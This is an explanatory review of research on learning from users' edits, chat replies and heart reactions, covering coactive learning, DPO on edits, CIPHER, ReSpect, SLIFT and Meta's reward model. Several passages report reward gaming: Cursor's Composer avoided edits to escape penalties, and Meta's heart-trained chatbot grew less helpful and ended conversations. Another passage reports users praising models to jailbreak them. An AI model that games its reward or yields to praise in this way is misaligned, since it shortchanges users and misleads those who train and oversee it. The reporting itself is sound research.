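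They also varied how much the simulated user improved each review, with target values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1. Better feedback led to faster learning, as the bound suggests, but even the weakest feedback was about as effective as dueling feedback. These values overstate the true $\alpha$, because they measured the gap to the best of the expert's 100 attempts, and an even better review probably exists. In a last experiment, they reversed some preferences, and CoRLL still learned with about 40% of the pairs mislabelled.

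### How much the simulation proves

The expert has two roles in these experiments, which favours coactive feedback. With minimally informative feedback, the expert writes every winning response and the learning model writes every losing one. Training on such pairs makes the model more like the expert even if the simulator picks the expert's responses at random. The reward then measures how characteristic a text is of the expert. A model that only imitated the expert would also score well, but the researchers did not include one in the comparison.

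Dueling feedback gives the learner much less information than an improved summary does. A choice between two summaries is a single yes or no about texts the model could already write, whereas an improved summary can contain 50 tokens from the model that defines the reward. Feedback that rewrites only the last few tokens reveals less of the expert's writing and is closer to real editing, but the comparison with dueling feedback didn't include it. Tucker and colleagues say the two kinds of feedback aren't directly comparable, because developers can collect edits passively. Passive collection doesn't show that a person's edit would teach a model more than the same person's choice.

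The noise was also milder than one would expect from the error rates. When none of the expert's responses beat the draft, the simulator returned the best of them, so the response was as close to the draft in reward as the available ones allowed, and still in the expert's style. The reversed preferences in the IMDB experiment were similar, since the simulator normally chose the best response that was worse than the draft. With rewritten endings, successful training should even push the error rate towards 50%, because once the model writes endings as good as the expert's, a new one is as likely to be worse as better. The experiments didn't include much larger mistakes, such as a manager accidentally deleting the date of a meeting, though CoRLL may tolerate those too.

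Tucker and colleagues hope that coactive learning will let a model adapt to an individual. Their learning curves extend to about 80,000 pairs for summaries and 40,000 for the assistant. A manager who edits 20 emails every working day makes about 5,000 edits a year, so collecting 40,000 would take eight years. Useful gains may come much sooner, but the experiments trained on preferences pooled from many people and never tested personalisation. A company could collect enough edits quickly by pooling them across many users, but this would average their tastes. The researchers point out that this favours companies that already have many users, and that users should know what happens to their edits.

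Strictly speaking, the experiments show that a model can learn from another model that improves its drafts, which is useful in itself. Tucker and colleagues mention that Constitutional AI, in which a language model revises answers according to written principles, would fit into coactive learning. For learning from people's edits, the 2024 results are a proof of concept on models that are now well behind the best.

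### Edits by real people

Researchers have since trained models on people's edits, but mostly using fixed datasets. Misra and colleagues tested models that keep adapting to a user's edits, but they also used a language model as the user and left a study with people to future work.

Fixed collections can at least show whether real edits carry a usable preference, and in translation they do. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) used machine translations that human editors had corrected, 7,000 from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. Before training, their language model gave the corrected German version a higher average probability per token than the original in 58% of test pairs. Training with IPO raised this to 68% and also raised an automatic measure of translation quality. In Russian, IPO alone did much worse than training the model to imitate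 the corrections. The untrained model often translated the instruction instead of the text, and learning which of two translations is better does little for a model that rarely produces either. CoRLL also needs a model whose drafts are worth editing.

Edits can also be used to train a model to judge writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that experts had edited to train reward models to prefer the edited versions, in some cases also using quality scores for both versions. Their best model matched 74% of the human judgments in a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. Nine experienced writers agreed with its choices 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when it rated one text more than a point higher on a ten-point scale. A developer can also pay for edits, as in *HelpSteer3* (2025), where annotators described the faults in a model's responses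 and a separate group used that feedback to edit them. Unlike users, those editors weren't changing a text for their own use.

Real edits are also incomplete, as coactive learning assumes. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed texts by 81 participants, who wrote pieces such as wedding vows and apology letters, some from scratch and some by editing an AI draft. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the results remained much closer to AI writing than to that person's unaided writing. Participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style just as well as their unaided ones. A model that learned from these edits would receive no further correction once its drafts satisfied the writer, even if they still didn't sound like the writer by the researchers' measure.

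A more serious problem is that people often know things the model doesn't. Doctors who use AI to draft notes may add a test result that was never in the recording or the patient's file. The edited note is better, but the model can't learn from it when to include such a result. It can only learn that notes with test results are better, and may start inventing them. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined drafts and edits from 30,000 real medical encounters and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. CoRLL's simulated user couldn't cause this problem, because the expert saw only the same prompt as the learning model.

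Jeong and colleagues measured the effect using hospital summaries from a public dataset. They simulated the edits by having a language model revise AI drafts to match what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits brought the model's drafts closer to the clinicians' summaries but also increased unsupported content. When the researchers first removed unsupported changes and those reflecting personal style, the model kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to its input. They trained the model to imitate the edited text, but training on preference pairs would also reward unsupported changes in that text.

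Edits also go out of date. In CoRLL the user always edits a draft by the current model, whereas a company may have years of corrections to drafts by older systems. A corrected old draft can be worse than what the new model writes unaided. The slack in the theorem is then large, because the correction does not improve on the current proposal. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, met this problem in English-to-Hindi translation at Amazon. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on 24,000 corrections of older systems' output, selected for improvements in style and punctuation. Ordinary DPO made no measurable difference to the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks.

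Their alternative lowers the probability of both the old draft and its correction, but lowers the draft's more, so the model learns what the editor disliked without copying the corrected text. A second term penalises the model if it becomes less likely to write its own original translation, and a third limits how far its predictions can shift at each token. The share of translations that passed every check rose by 14.9 percentage points, or by 7.4 without the third term. Professional translators who judged 2,000 of the translations found a similar gain of 13.8 points, although slightly fewer translations passed the accuracy check. For Turkish, the researchers used 10,000 corrections without selecting them, and the gain on the automatic checks was 4.6 points.

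## Three ways to learn from a user's edits

CoRLL treats each edit as a preference for the edited version over the draft. A developer can also train a model to imitate the edited version, or measure how much the user changed and train the model to write drafts that need less editing. Misra and colleagues analysed all three approaches, and tested the first two separately and combined.

### One email, three training signals

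Suppose the assistant drafts: "Sorry, I have to move our Tuesday meeting to Thursday. Sorry again for the trouble." The manager deletes the second sentence and sends the rest.

| Use of the edit | Training data | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The request and the sent email | Makes the whole sent email more likely, including the apology still in it |
| Preference | The sent email as winner, the draft as loser | Makes stopping after "Thursday" more likely relative to apologising again |
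| Cost | The request, the draft and a cost of 0.33 | Makes such drafts less likely, without showing what was wrong with them |

The cost here is an edit distance: the smallest number of words the manager has to insert, delete or replace (5), divided by the number of words in the draft (15). The preference affects only the ending. A language model writes from left to right and both versions begin with the same ten words, so the probabilities of those words, including the first apology, cancel in the DPO loss.

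If the manager sends a draft unchanged, the draft can still serve as a training target, and its edit cost is zero. But DPO learns nothing from the pair, because the draft and the sent version are identical and neither is preferred.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how serious a fault is. If the draft named the wrong day, the manager would replace one word, an edit distance of 0.07. That is a fifth of the distance for the extra apology, though the wrong day would do more harm. The cost-sensitive perceptron also uses the user's effort, but only to decide how far to move towards the improved version.

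### A model of the user

In the setting of Misra and colleagues, a developer has a log of contexts $x$, drafts $y$ from a reference model, and edited versions $\bar y$. After training, the assistant writes new drafts for $T$ rounds and tries to keep the total edit cost low. If $c(x,y)$ is the average cost of a draft, the ideal model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

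This is the formula behind DPO, with the negative of the cost as the reward. The amount of editing defines the reward here, so a draft is good if the user will leave most of it alone. In coactive learning, an edit is only evidence about the reward.

Let $q(\bar y\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the user turns $y$ into $\bar y$. The main assumption is what Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

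$$\frac{q(\bar y\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,\bar y)}=\frac{\pi^*(\bar y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

If the ideal model is five times as likely to write the short email as the long one, the manager must be five times as likely to edit the long one into the short one as to do the reverse. The theory also assumes that the user turns any draft into the ideal model's most likely output with probability at least $\gamma$.

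These assumptions imply that editing brings texts closer to the ideal. The distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs. One pass of editing multiplies the distance from the ideal by at most $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, a distance of 0.8 falls to 0.6 or less.

The balance equation also justifies using DPO on edits. The same two texts can enter the log because the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $\bar y$, or the other way round. The probability that $\bar y$ is the edited version is therefore

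$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(\bar y\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(\bar y\mid x,y)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\bar y\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,\bar y)}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,\bar y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Substituting the balance equation and then the formula for the ideal model gives the right-hand side. This is the Bradley-Terry model that DPO assumes, even though the user wrote one of the two texts.

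Real users are unlikely to satisfy the balance equation exactly. A manager who always deletes second apologies and never adds one violates it, because the ratio on the left would be infinite. Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who does satisfy it, but this user ignores the draft. With four possible emails and $\gamma$ = 0.5, the user would send the best one 62.5% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time.

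### What each method needs

The table shows roughly how many edits are enough to bring a model within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal, ignoring constant factors. $M$ is the number of models the developer could end up with, $K$ is the number of possible cost functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure.

| Method | Edits needed | Shortfall that more edits can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $\log(M/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | Up to the order of $(1-\gamma)D$ |
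| Preference (DPO) | $C\log(M/\delta)/(\beta^2\sigma'(-V)^2\varepsilon^2)$ | None |
| Cost | $(\log(M/\delta)+\bar C^2 d\log(K/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ | None |

Imitation needs the fewest assumptions about the data, but it only learns to write what users typically send. It works well if users edit thoroughly ($\gamma$ close to 1) or if the drafts were already nearly right (small $D$, where $D$ is the distance between the reference model and the ideal one).

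The developer can remove the shortfall by repeatedly having users edit the latest model's drafts and training on those edits. Each cycle multiplies the distance by $1-\gamma$ again, apart from errors due to limited data. In the example above, the distance would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, then 0.45, then 0.34. Misra and colleagues prove that with increasingly long cycles, total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$.

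DPO has no such floor, but its training pairs have to cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. $C$ measures how far they fall short. $V$ limits how far training can move the model's probabilities from the reference model's, and raising it from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of edits required by about 870.

Half-finished edits can hurt DPO even though its bound doesn't contain $\gamma$. One step of the proof assumes that the edited texts come from the ideal model, which is false when users improve drafts only partway. If users leave nine in ten drafts unchanged, for instance, DPO learns from only a tenth of the log and needs about ten times as many rounds.

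The cost method first learns to predict the cost of a draft, then uses reinforcement learning to find drafts with a low predicted cost. It doesn't need the balance equation. It works best if costs follow a simple pattern (small $d$) and the reference model writes good drafts fairly often (small $\bar C$). If the ideal model always writes an email that the reference model writes 1% of the time, $\bar C^2$ is 100. To avoid drafts whose predicted cost is low only because the log contains nothing like them, the method assumes the highest cost consistent with the data. Computing this is impractical for language models, so Misra and colleagues left the method out of their experiments.

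### Combining the methods

Developers rarely know how thoroughly users edit, so Misra and colleagues propose two ways to combine the methods. One, early ensembling, trains a single model on the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the imitation loss.

Late ensembling trains several models separately and lets a bandit algorithm choose among them while people use the assistant. In round $t$, it picks the model with the lowest value of

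$$\text{average edit cost so far}\;-\;\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $N$ is how often it has used that model and $\alpha$ controls how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 rounds model A has an average cost of 0.30 over 90 uses, and model B has 0.40 over 10 uses. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, the values are 0.23 for A and 0.20 for B, so the assistant tries B again in case its early results were bad luck.

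### Results with simulated users

The two test tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). The user has a different hidden preference for each type of source document, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The assistant sees neither the preference nor the type of document, so it has to learn which style suits which content.

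Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, using the language model Qwen3 32B to simulate the user. A strong user edited each draft to meet every part of the preference, while a weak user edited it to meet only some parts, picked at random. The same ideal text would satisfy both, but the weak user approaches it more slowly, which corresponds to a lower $\gamma$.

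Each test lasted 200 rounds, all with a strong user. The researchers then repeated the tests with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, without retraining the assistant. The table shows the average edit cost with the original user, then with the new one. The edit cost can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
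|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| Imitation | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| DPO | 1.08 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 |

Imitation behaved as the theory predicts. It nearly halved the editing that summaries needed after training on strong edits, but barely helped after training on weak ones. DPO did better than imitation on both tasks after training on weak edits. The theory doesn't explain why training with DPO on strong edits made summaries worse than no training did. One possible cause is that the DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, a problem the researchers only partly fixed by trimming the output.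 The researchers also chose training settings by how likely each model was to write the users' edited texts, which suits imitation better than DPO.

Adding the imitation loss to DPO helped greatly with summaries, but after weak edits it did much worse on emails than DPO alone. The late ensemble was more consistent, though it never had the lowest cost because it uses worse models in some rounds. Misra and colleagues judge each method by its largest gap to the best method across the four settings. With the original user, this gap was 0.16 for both ensembles, 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. The late ensemble's lead over the early one was far smaller than the variation between runs.

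The ranking of methods changed little with the new user. But this was an easy test of adaptation, because the hidden preferences stayed the same and only the model simulating the user changed. The new user also edited less in general, even when the assistant was untrained.

### Writing the preference down

Gao and colleagues had designed these tasks for an approach that leaves the language model's weights alone. In their framework, PRELUDE, the assistant infers a description of the user's taste from past edits and adds it to the prompt. Their algorithm, CIPHER, does this in four steps:

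1. It compares the new context with earlier ones, using embeddings, and retrieves the descriptions stored with the one or five most similar.
2. If there are several, a language model merges them into one.
3. The assistant writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. If the user changes little, CIPHER stores the same description with the new context. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

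The exception for small edits matters because a language model asked to explain an unedited draft tends to conclude that the user has no preferences.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 rounds, in tokens.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all contexts, continually updated | 57,915 | 26,852 |
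| Five edits from similar contexts in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five similar contexts | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, CIPHER closed 37% of the gap between no learning and writing with the true preference, and for emails it closed 72%. With different embeddings, it reduced the edit distance for emails by 73%. Using a single description for all contexts made summaries worse than no learning, since a style that suits a film review may be wrong for a news story. In a small check, three people edited summaries to match preferences they had been given. 60% of CIPHER's summaries needed no changes, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference.

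A written description has practical advantages. CIPHER improved within 200 rounds, whereas Misra and colleagues trained on at least 10,000 edits. The user can also read the description and correct it, and a company doesn't have to train a separate model for each person. However, Misra and colleagues didn't compare their methods with CIPHER, and the two papers used different models and measured editing differently, so it isn't clear which approach reduces editing more.

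CIPHER also depends on a language model interpreting each edit correctly, which is still difficult. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) gave models a piece of AI-written code and a developer's first change to it, and asked them to predict the final version. On 15 problems written for the test, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. In 71% of their errors, leading models changed the developer's edit back to the AI's version.

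### When edits mislead

An edit can only correct what the user notices. In a study described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Depending on the error, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts entirely unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what isn't there, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes.

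Imitation trains the model to repeat any error the physician misses. The cost method counts an unedited draft as perfect, even if it contains a harmful error. DPO learns nothing from an unedited draft, and if the physician edits something else, the missed error is in both versions and has little effect on the comparison. DPO therefore reinforces missed errors the least, but it doesn't correct them either.

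Users also make changes for reasons the model can't know or shouldn't generalise. Jeong and colleagues dealt with such changes in clinicians' edits by splitting each edited note into individual changes and undoing only the unwanted ones, keeping the rest for training. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the original model's summaries more faithful to the records than those of a model trained on all the edits. When the researchers removed unsupported changes before training, the nurse practitioners judged the new model at least as faithful as the original in nine.

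Deciding which changes reflect personal taste was harder. The language model that sorted them agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. Removing the changes it labelled personal also reduced the improvement for two of the three models. An edit doesn't show whether it corrects a fault or expresses a taste, and a developer who wants to personalise an assistant would want to keep the edits that express taste.

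Many users don't edit at all. Liang and colleagues collected 53,600 snapshots of changes that 1,141 developers made to AI-written code, mostly from models of 2024 and early 2025. Developers tended to keep a suggestion nearly whole or delete it, and abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes. In 36% of cases, they had written less than 5% of the final code. A deletion is a large edit, but it provides no better version to learn from. The dataset also contains only suggestions that developers accepted at first, not those they rejected immediately.

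Health professionals are even more selective. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 of them used only 19.4% of the replies an AI system drafted. The unused drafts produced no edits, so a model trained on edits would learn mainly from drafts that were already good enough to use. An unused draft wasn't necessarily rejected, though, since most of the messages received no reply.

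Edit distance is a common measure in trials of AI-drafted replies, but it doesn't measure the value of a change or the time it takes. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), an AI draft suggested that a woman's constant nausea might be caused by her acid reflux drug and resolved by adjusting her diet. Her physician asked instead whether she could be pregnant. The question is short but could change her treatment. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations and found that adapting drafts to individual physicians reduced editing by 26%, though they have yet to measure how much time this saves. Reading a draft takes time even if the physician changes nothing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that many clinicians felt AI drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

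A model trained to reduce corrections may also find ways to avoid them without improving its work. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, turns users' responses into rewards for its Composer model and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this training made the assistant's changes 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code. But Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

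## Replies and reactions in chat as feedback

In a chat window, people usually respond to an answer instead of editing it. If the manager from the email example asked a chatbot for the draft, the response might take one of these forms:

| Response | Example | What the system still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that says what to change | "Shorter and less apologetic" | The better email |
| A reply that only shows displeasure | "That's not what I wanted" | The fault and the better email |
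| A reaction | A heart on the draft | Any comparison with another email |

Only the first response describes an improvement, and the system still has to write the improved email itself. In coactive learning, the user supplies $\bar{y}$, which is good evidence that it is better than $y$. Here the user may never see $\bar{y}$, so the system can only assume it is better.

### Learning from whether a reply was positive

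One approach uses only whether the user seemed satisfied and ignores what they wanted to change. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had a model reread its past exchanges, label each of its actions according to what the user wrote next, and train on the labels. Their method, ReSpect, relies on approval and frustration being easier to recognise than the task is to perform. For example, someone who overhears "no, the other one" can tell that something went wrong without knowing what the speakers are looking at.

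The researchers tested ReSpect in a game where a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person describes three to five of them over up to 20 turns, and the model has to select exactly those shapes. The model had 8 billion parameters and was first trained on 25 games between people. After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the model labelled the playing model's actions, and the researchers retrained the playing model on the actions labelled positive.

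Over six rounds, the model's game completion rate rose from 31% to 82%. People's growing experience with the game doesn't explain this, because when the researchers brought back the first version of the model for the last round, it still completed only 33% of games. The labels were also fairly reliable, since human annotators judged that more than 90% of the actions labelled positive had received positive or neutral feedback.

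Adding the negative labels to training made results worse. Ten shapes allow 1,024 selections, so ruling out one reveals little about which is right. ReSpect also discards the content of a correction. If the person types "no, the one with a tail", the model learns nothing about tails unless it then picks the right shape and the person approves. The model can't learn in this way from requests it never gets right.

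### Feedback in everyday conversations

Ordinary chats are harder to interpret than a game with one shared goal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public chat collections. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots, so its conversations are shorter and include more odd test questions.

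The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. Feedback became more common as conversations went on. In LMSYS, it appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and in 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. The LMSYS figures are probably too high for chats in general, because earlier researchers had found feedback in those conversations. Most of the feedback was negative.

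Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of these users were using praise to encourage the model to ignore its safety rules, known as "jailbreaking". A model trained on every praised answer would learn to comply with such requests. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that malicious users could teach a model harmful behaviour by approving of it.

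Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback. They had GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write two sets of new answers, one based on the request, the original answer and the user's complaint, and the other based on the request alone. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answers to the original requests, using 20,000 conversations in each training run.

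| Source of feedback and model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback improved results in three of the four cases on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers. It made results worse in every case on WildBench, which consists of real requests that are more than five times as long on average. One explanation is that targeted corrections help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Liu and colleagues also suggest that users in WildBench already state clearly what they want, while training on feedback teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes.

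The second explanation fits how they built the training data. Suppose the manager replies to the email, "You should have offered them lunch." The training example pairs the original request, which never mentioned lunch, with an email that offers it. The model may then learn to offer lunch to other users' clients too. Clinicians' edits cause a similar problem when they add facts that were not available to the model.

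Errors in detecting feedback may also have contributed. GPT-4o mini picked out the complaints, and in tests on full conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Some of the new answers therefore probably responded to messages that weren't complaints. The answers written from scratch didn't use these messages, so the errors couldn't distort them.

### Separating corrections from new wishes

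A system can also learn from a reply without writing a new answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model score its old answer twice, once given only the request and once with the user's next message added. For each token $y_i$ of the answer, they compute

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

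where $o$ is the user's message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the model gave "Sorry" a probability of 40% at first, and 10% after reading "less apologetic". Then $A_i$ is −1.39, and training makes the word less likely in response to the original request. Tokens that become more probable after the reply receive a positive value, and training reinforces them.

This method uses the content of the reply and applies it to individual words, whereas ReSpect gives a whole action one label. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, from 49.3% to 51.9%. The model also improved on tests of instruction-following, coding and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

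But the method still treats the whole message as a guide to how the model should have answered. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, first split each message into parts and decide how widely each part should apply. Suppose the manager writes, "I said Thursday, not Friday. Make it less apologetic. And book a room." Their system, SLIFT, would sort the three parts as follows:

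| Part of the message | Label | Reason | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I said Thursday, not Friday" | Fix | Every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it | Changes the model's default behaviour |
| "Make it less apologetic" | Spec | Some valid answers satisfy it and others don't | Teaches the model when such a change is appropriate |
| "And book a room" | Null | It is a separate request | None |

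SLIFT trains two small add-on networks for the same language model, the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns from the Fix parts with a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, and a second term in the loss keeps its predictions close to the original model's. The Specialist takes a request and the Generalist's answer, and either keeps the answer or writes instructions for changing it, which the Generalist follows once. The Specialist learns from past Spec parts but receives no feedback when it is in use, so it has to infer from the request whether this user would want fewer apologies.

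With simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' method reached 49.6. The gains were smaller with real feedback from WildChat users. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 improved by 3.8 percentage points on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, and by 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Its win rate on new requests from the same source as the training data rose by only about one point.

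Keeping the two kinds of change apart contributed to these gains. When the researchers trained the Fix and Spec parts into the model's default behaviour together, the IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. It fell to 57.6% when they trained the Specialist only on answers that needed changing, which meant it never learned to leave a good answer alone.

The feedback itself also limited the gains. Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the parts of real users' messages as Fix, the only label that justified a general change, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. Li and colleagues also had another model check whether the first reply in each conversation was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Of the simulated replies, 97.0% met all these criteria, compared with 50.4% of the real ones. Results with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate how much a system can learn from real ones.

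### When the judge misses the improvement

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) explain Liu and colleagues' results differently. They argue that feedback does improve answers, but that the language models used to compare answers often fail to detect the improvement.

To test this, they took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model insert errors of four kinds. In one example, a command that should delete only inactive accounts is missing that restriction, so it deletes every account. Two models then tried to improve each faulty answer, with or without feedback. A judge given the right correction checked whether the models had fixed the error.

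| Feedback given | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. A complaint without details is therefore useful to a model that can find the fault itself, though in this test the complaint was always justified.

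The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of real feedback. They first removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This left 48% of the feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

They then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. They looked at the cases where only the revision based on feedback had solved the problem, so a good judge should always prefer it. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose correctly in 55% of the cases with inserted errors and 34% of those with real errors. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, the figures were 81% and 54%.

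A likely reason is that a model also has trouble noticing, as a judge, an error it can't find by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72% for errors it could fix only with feedback. The judges also seemed to favour changes in style, while feedback led to more changes in content.

This weakens the evidence against feedback, because Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges. But it doesn't explain why feedback raised the scores GPT-4 gave on one of their benchmarks and lowered them on the other. The result for real conversations is also less certain than the one for inserted errors, because the automatic check agreed less with human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.81 for inserted errors and 0.24 for real feedback.

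The two studies also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised the answer that the user had complained about and did not train a model. Liu and colleagues tested whether the complaints made a model better at answering other people's requests. Feedback can be very useful for revising one answer but misleading for improving answers to other people, especially if the system doesn't separate errors from personal wishes.

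### Training on heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. This takes less effort than writing a reply but gives less information. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages do, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts.

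They then used this reward model in reinforcement learning, alongside one for helpfulness and one for safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot in live tests, each with at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores and safety violations in the table come from separate tests on fixed prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
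|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

With a 28% increase, about 1,280 messages in a million received a heart instead of 1,000. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they also had many more goodbyes. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish.

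The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style, and recommended using it together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

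These results show that a chatbot can please users more while helping them less. As the weight on hearts rose, people gave more of them and the helpfulness score fell by up to 16%. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual conversation. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is only a correlation, and people may return to a chatbot they enjoy whether or not it helps them.

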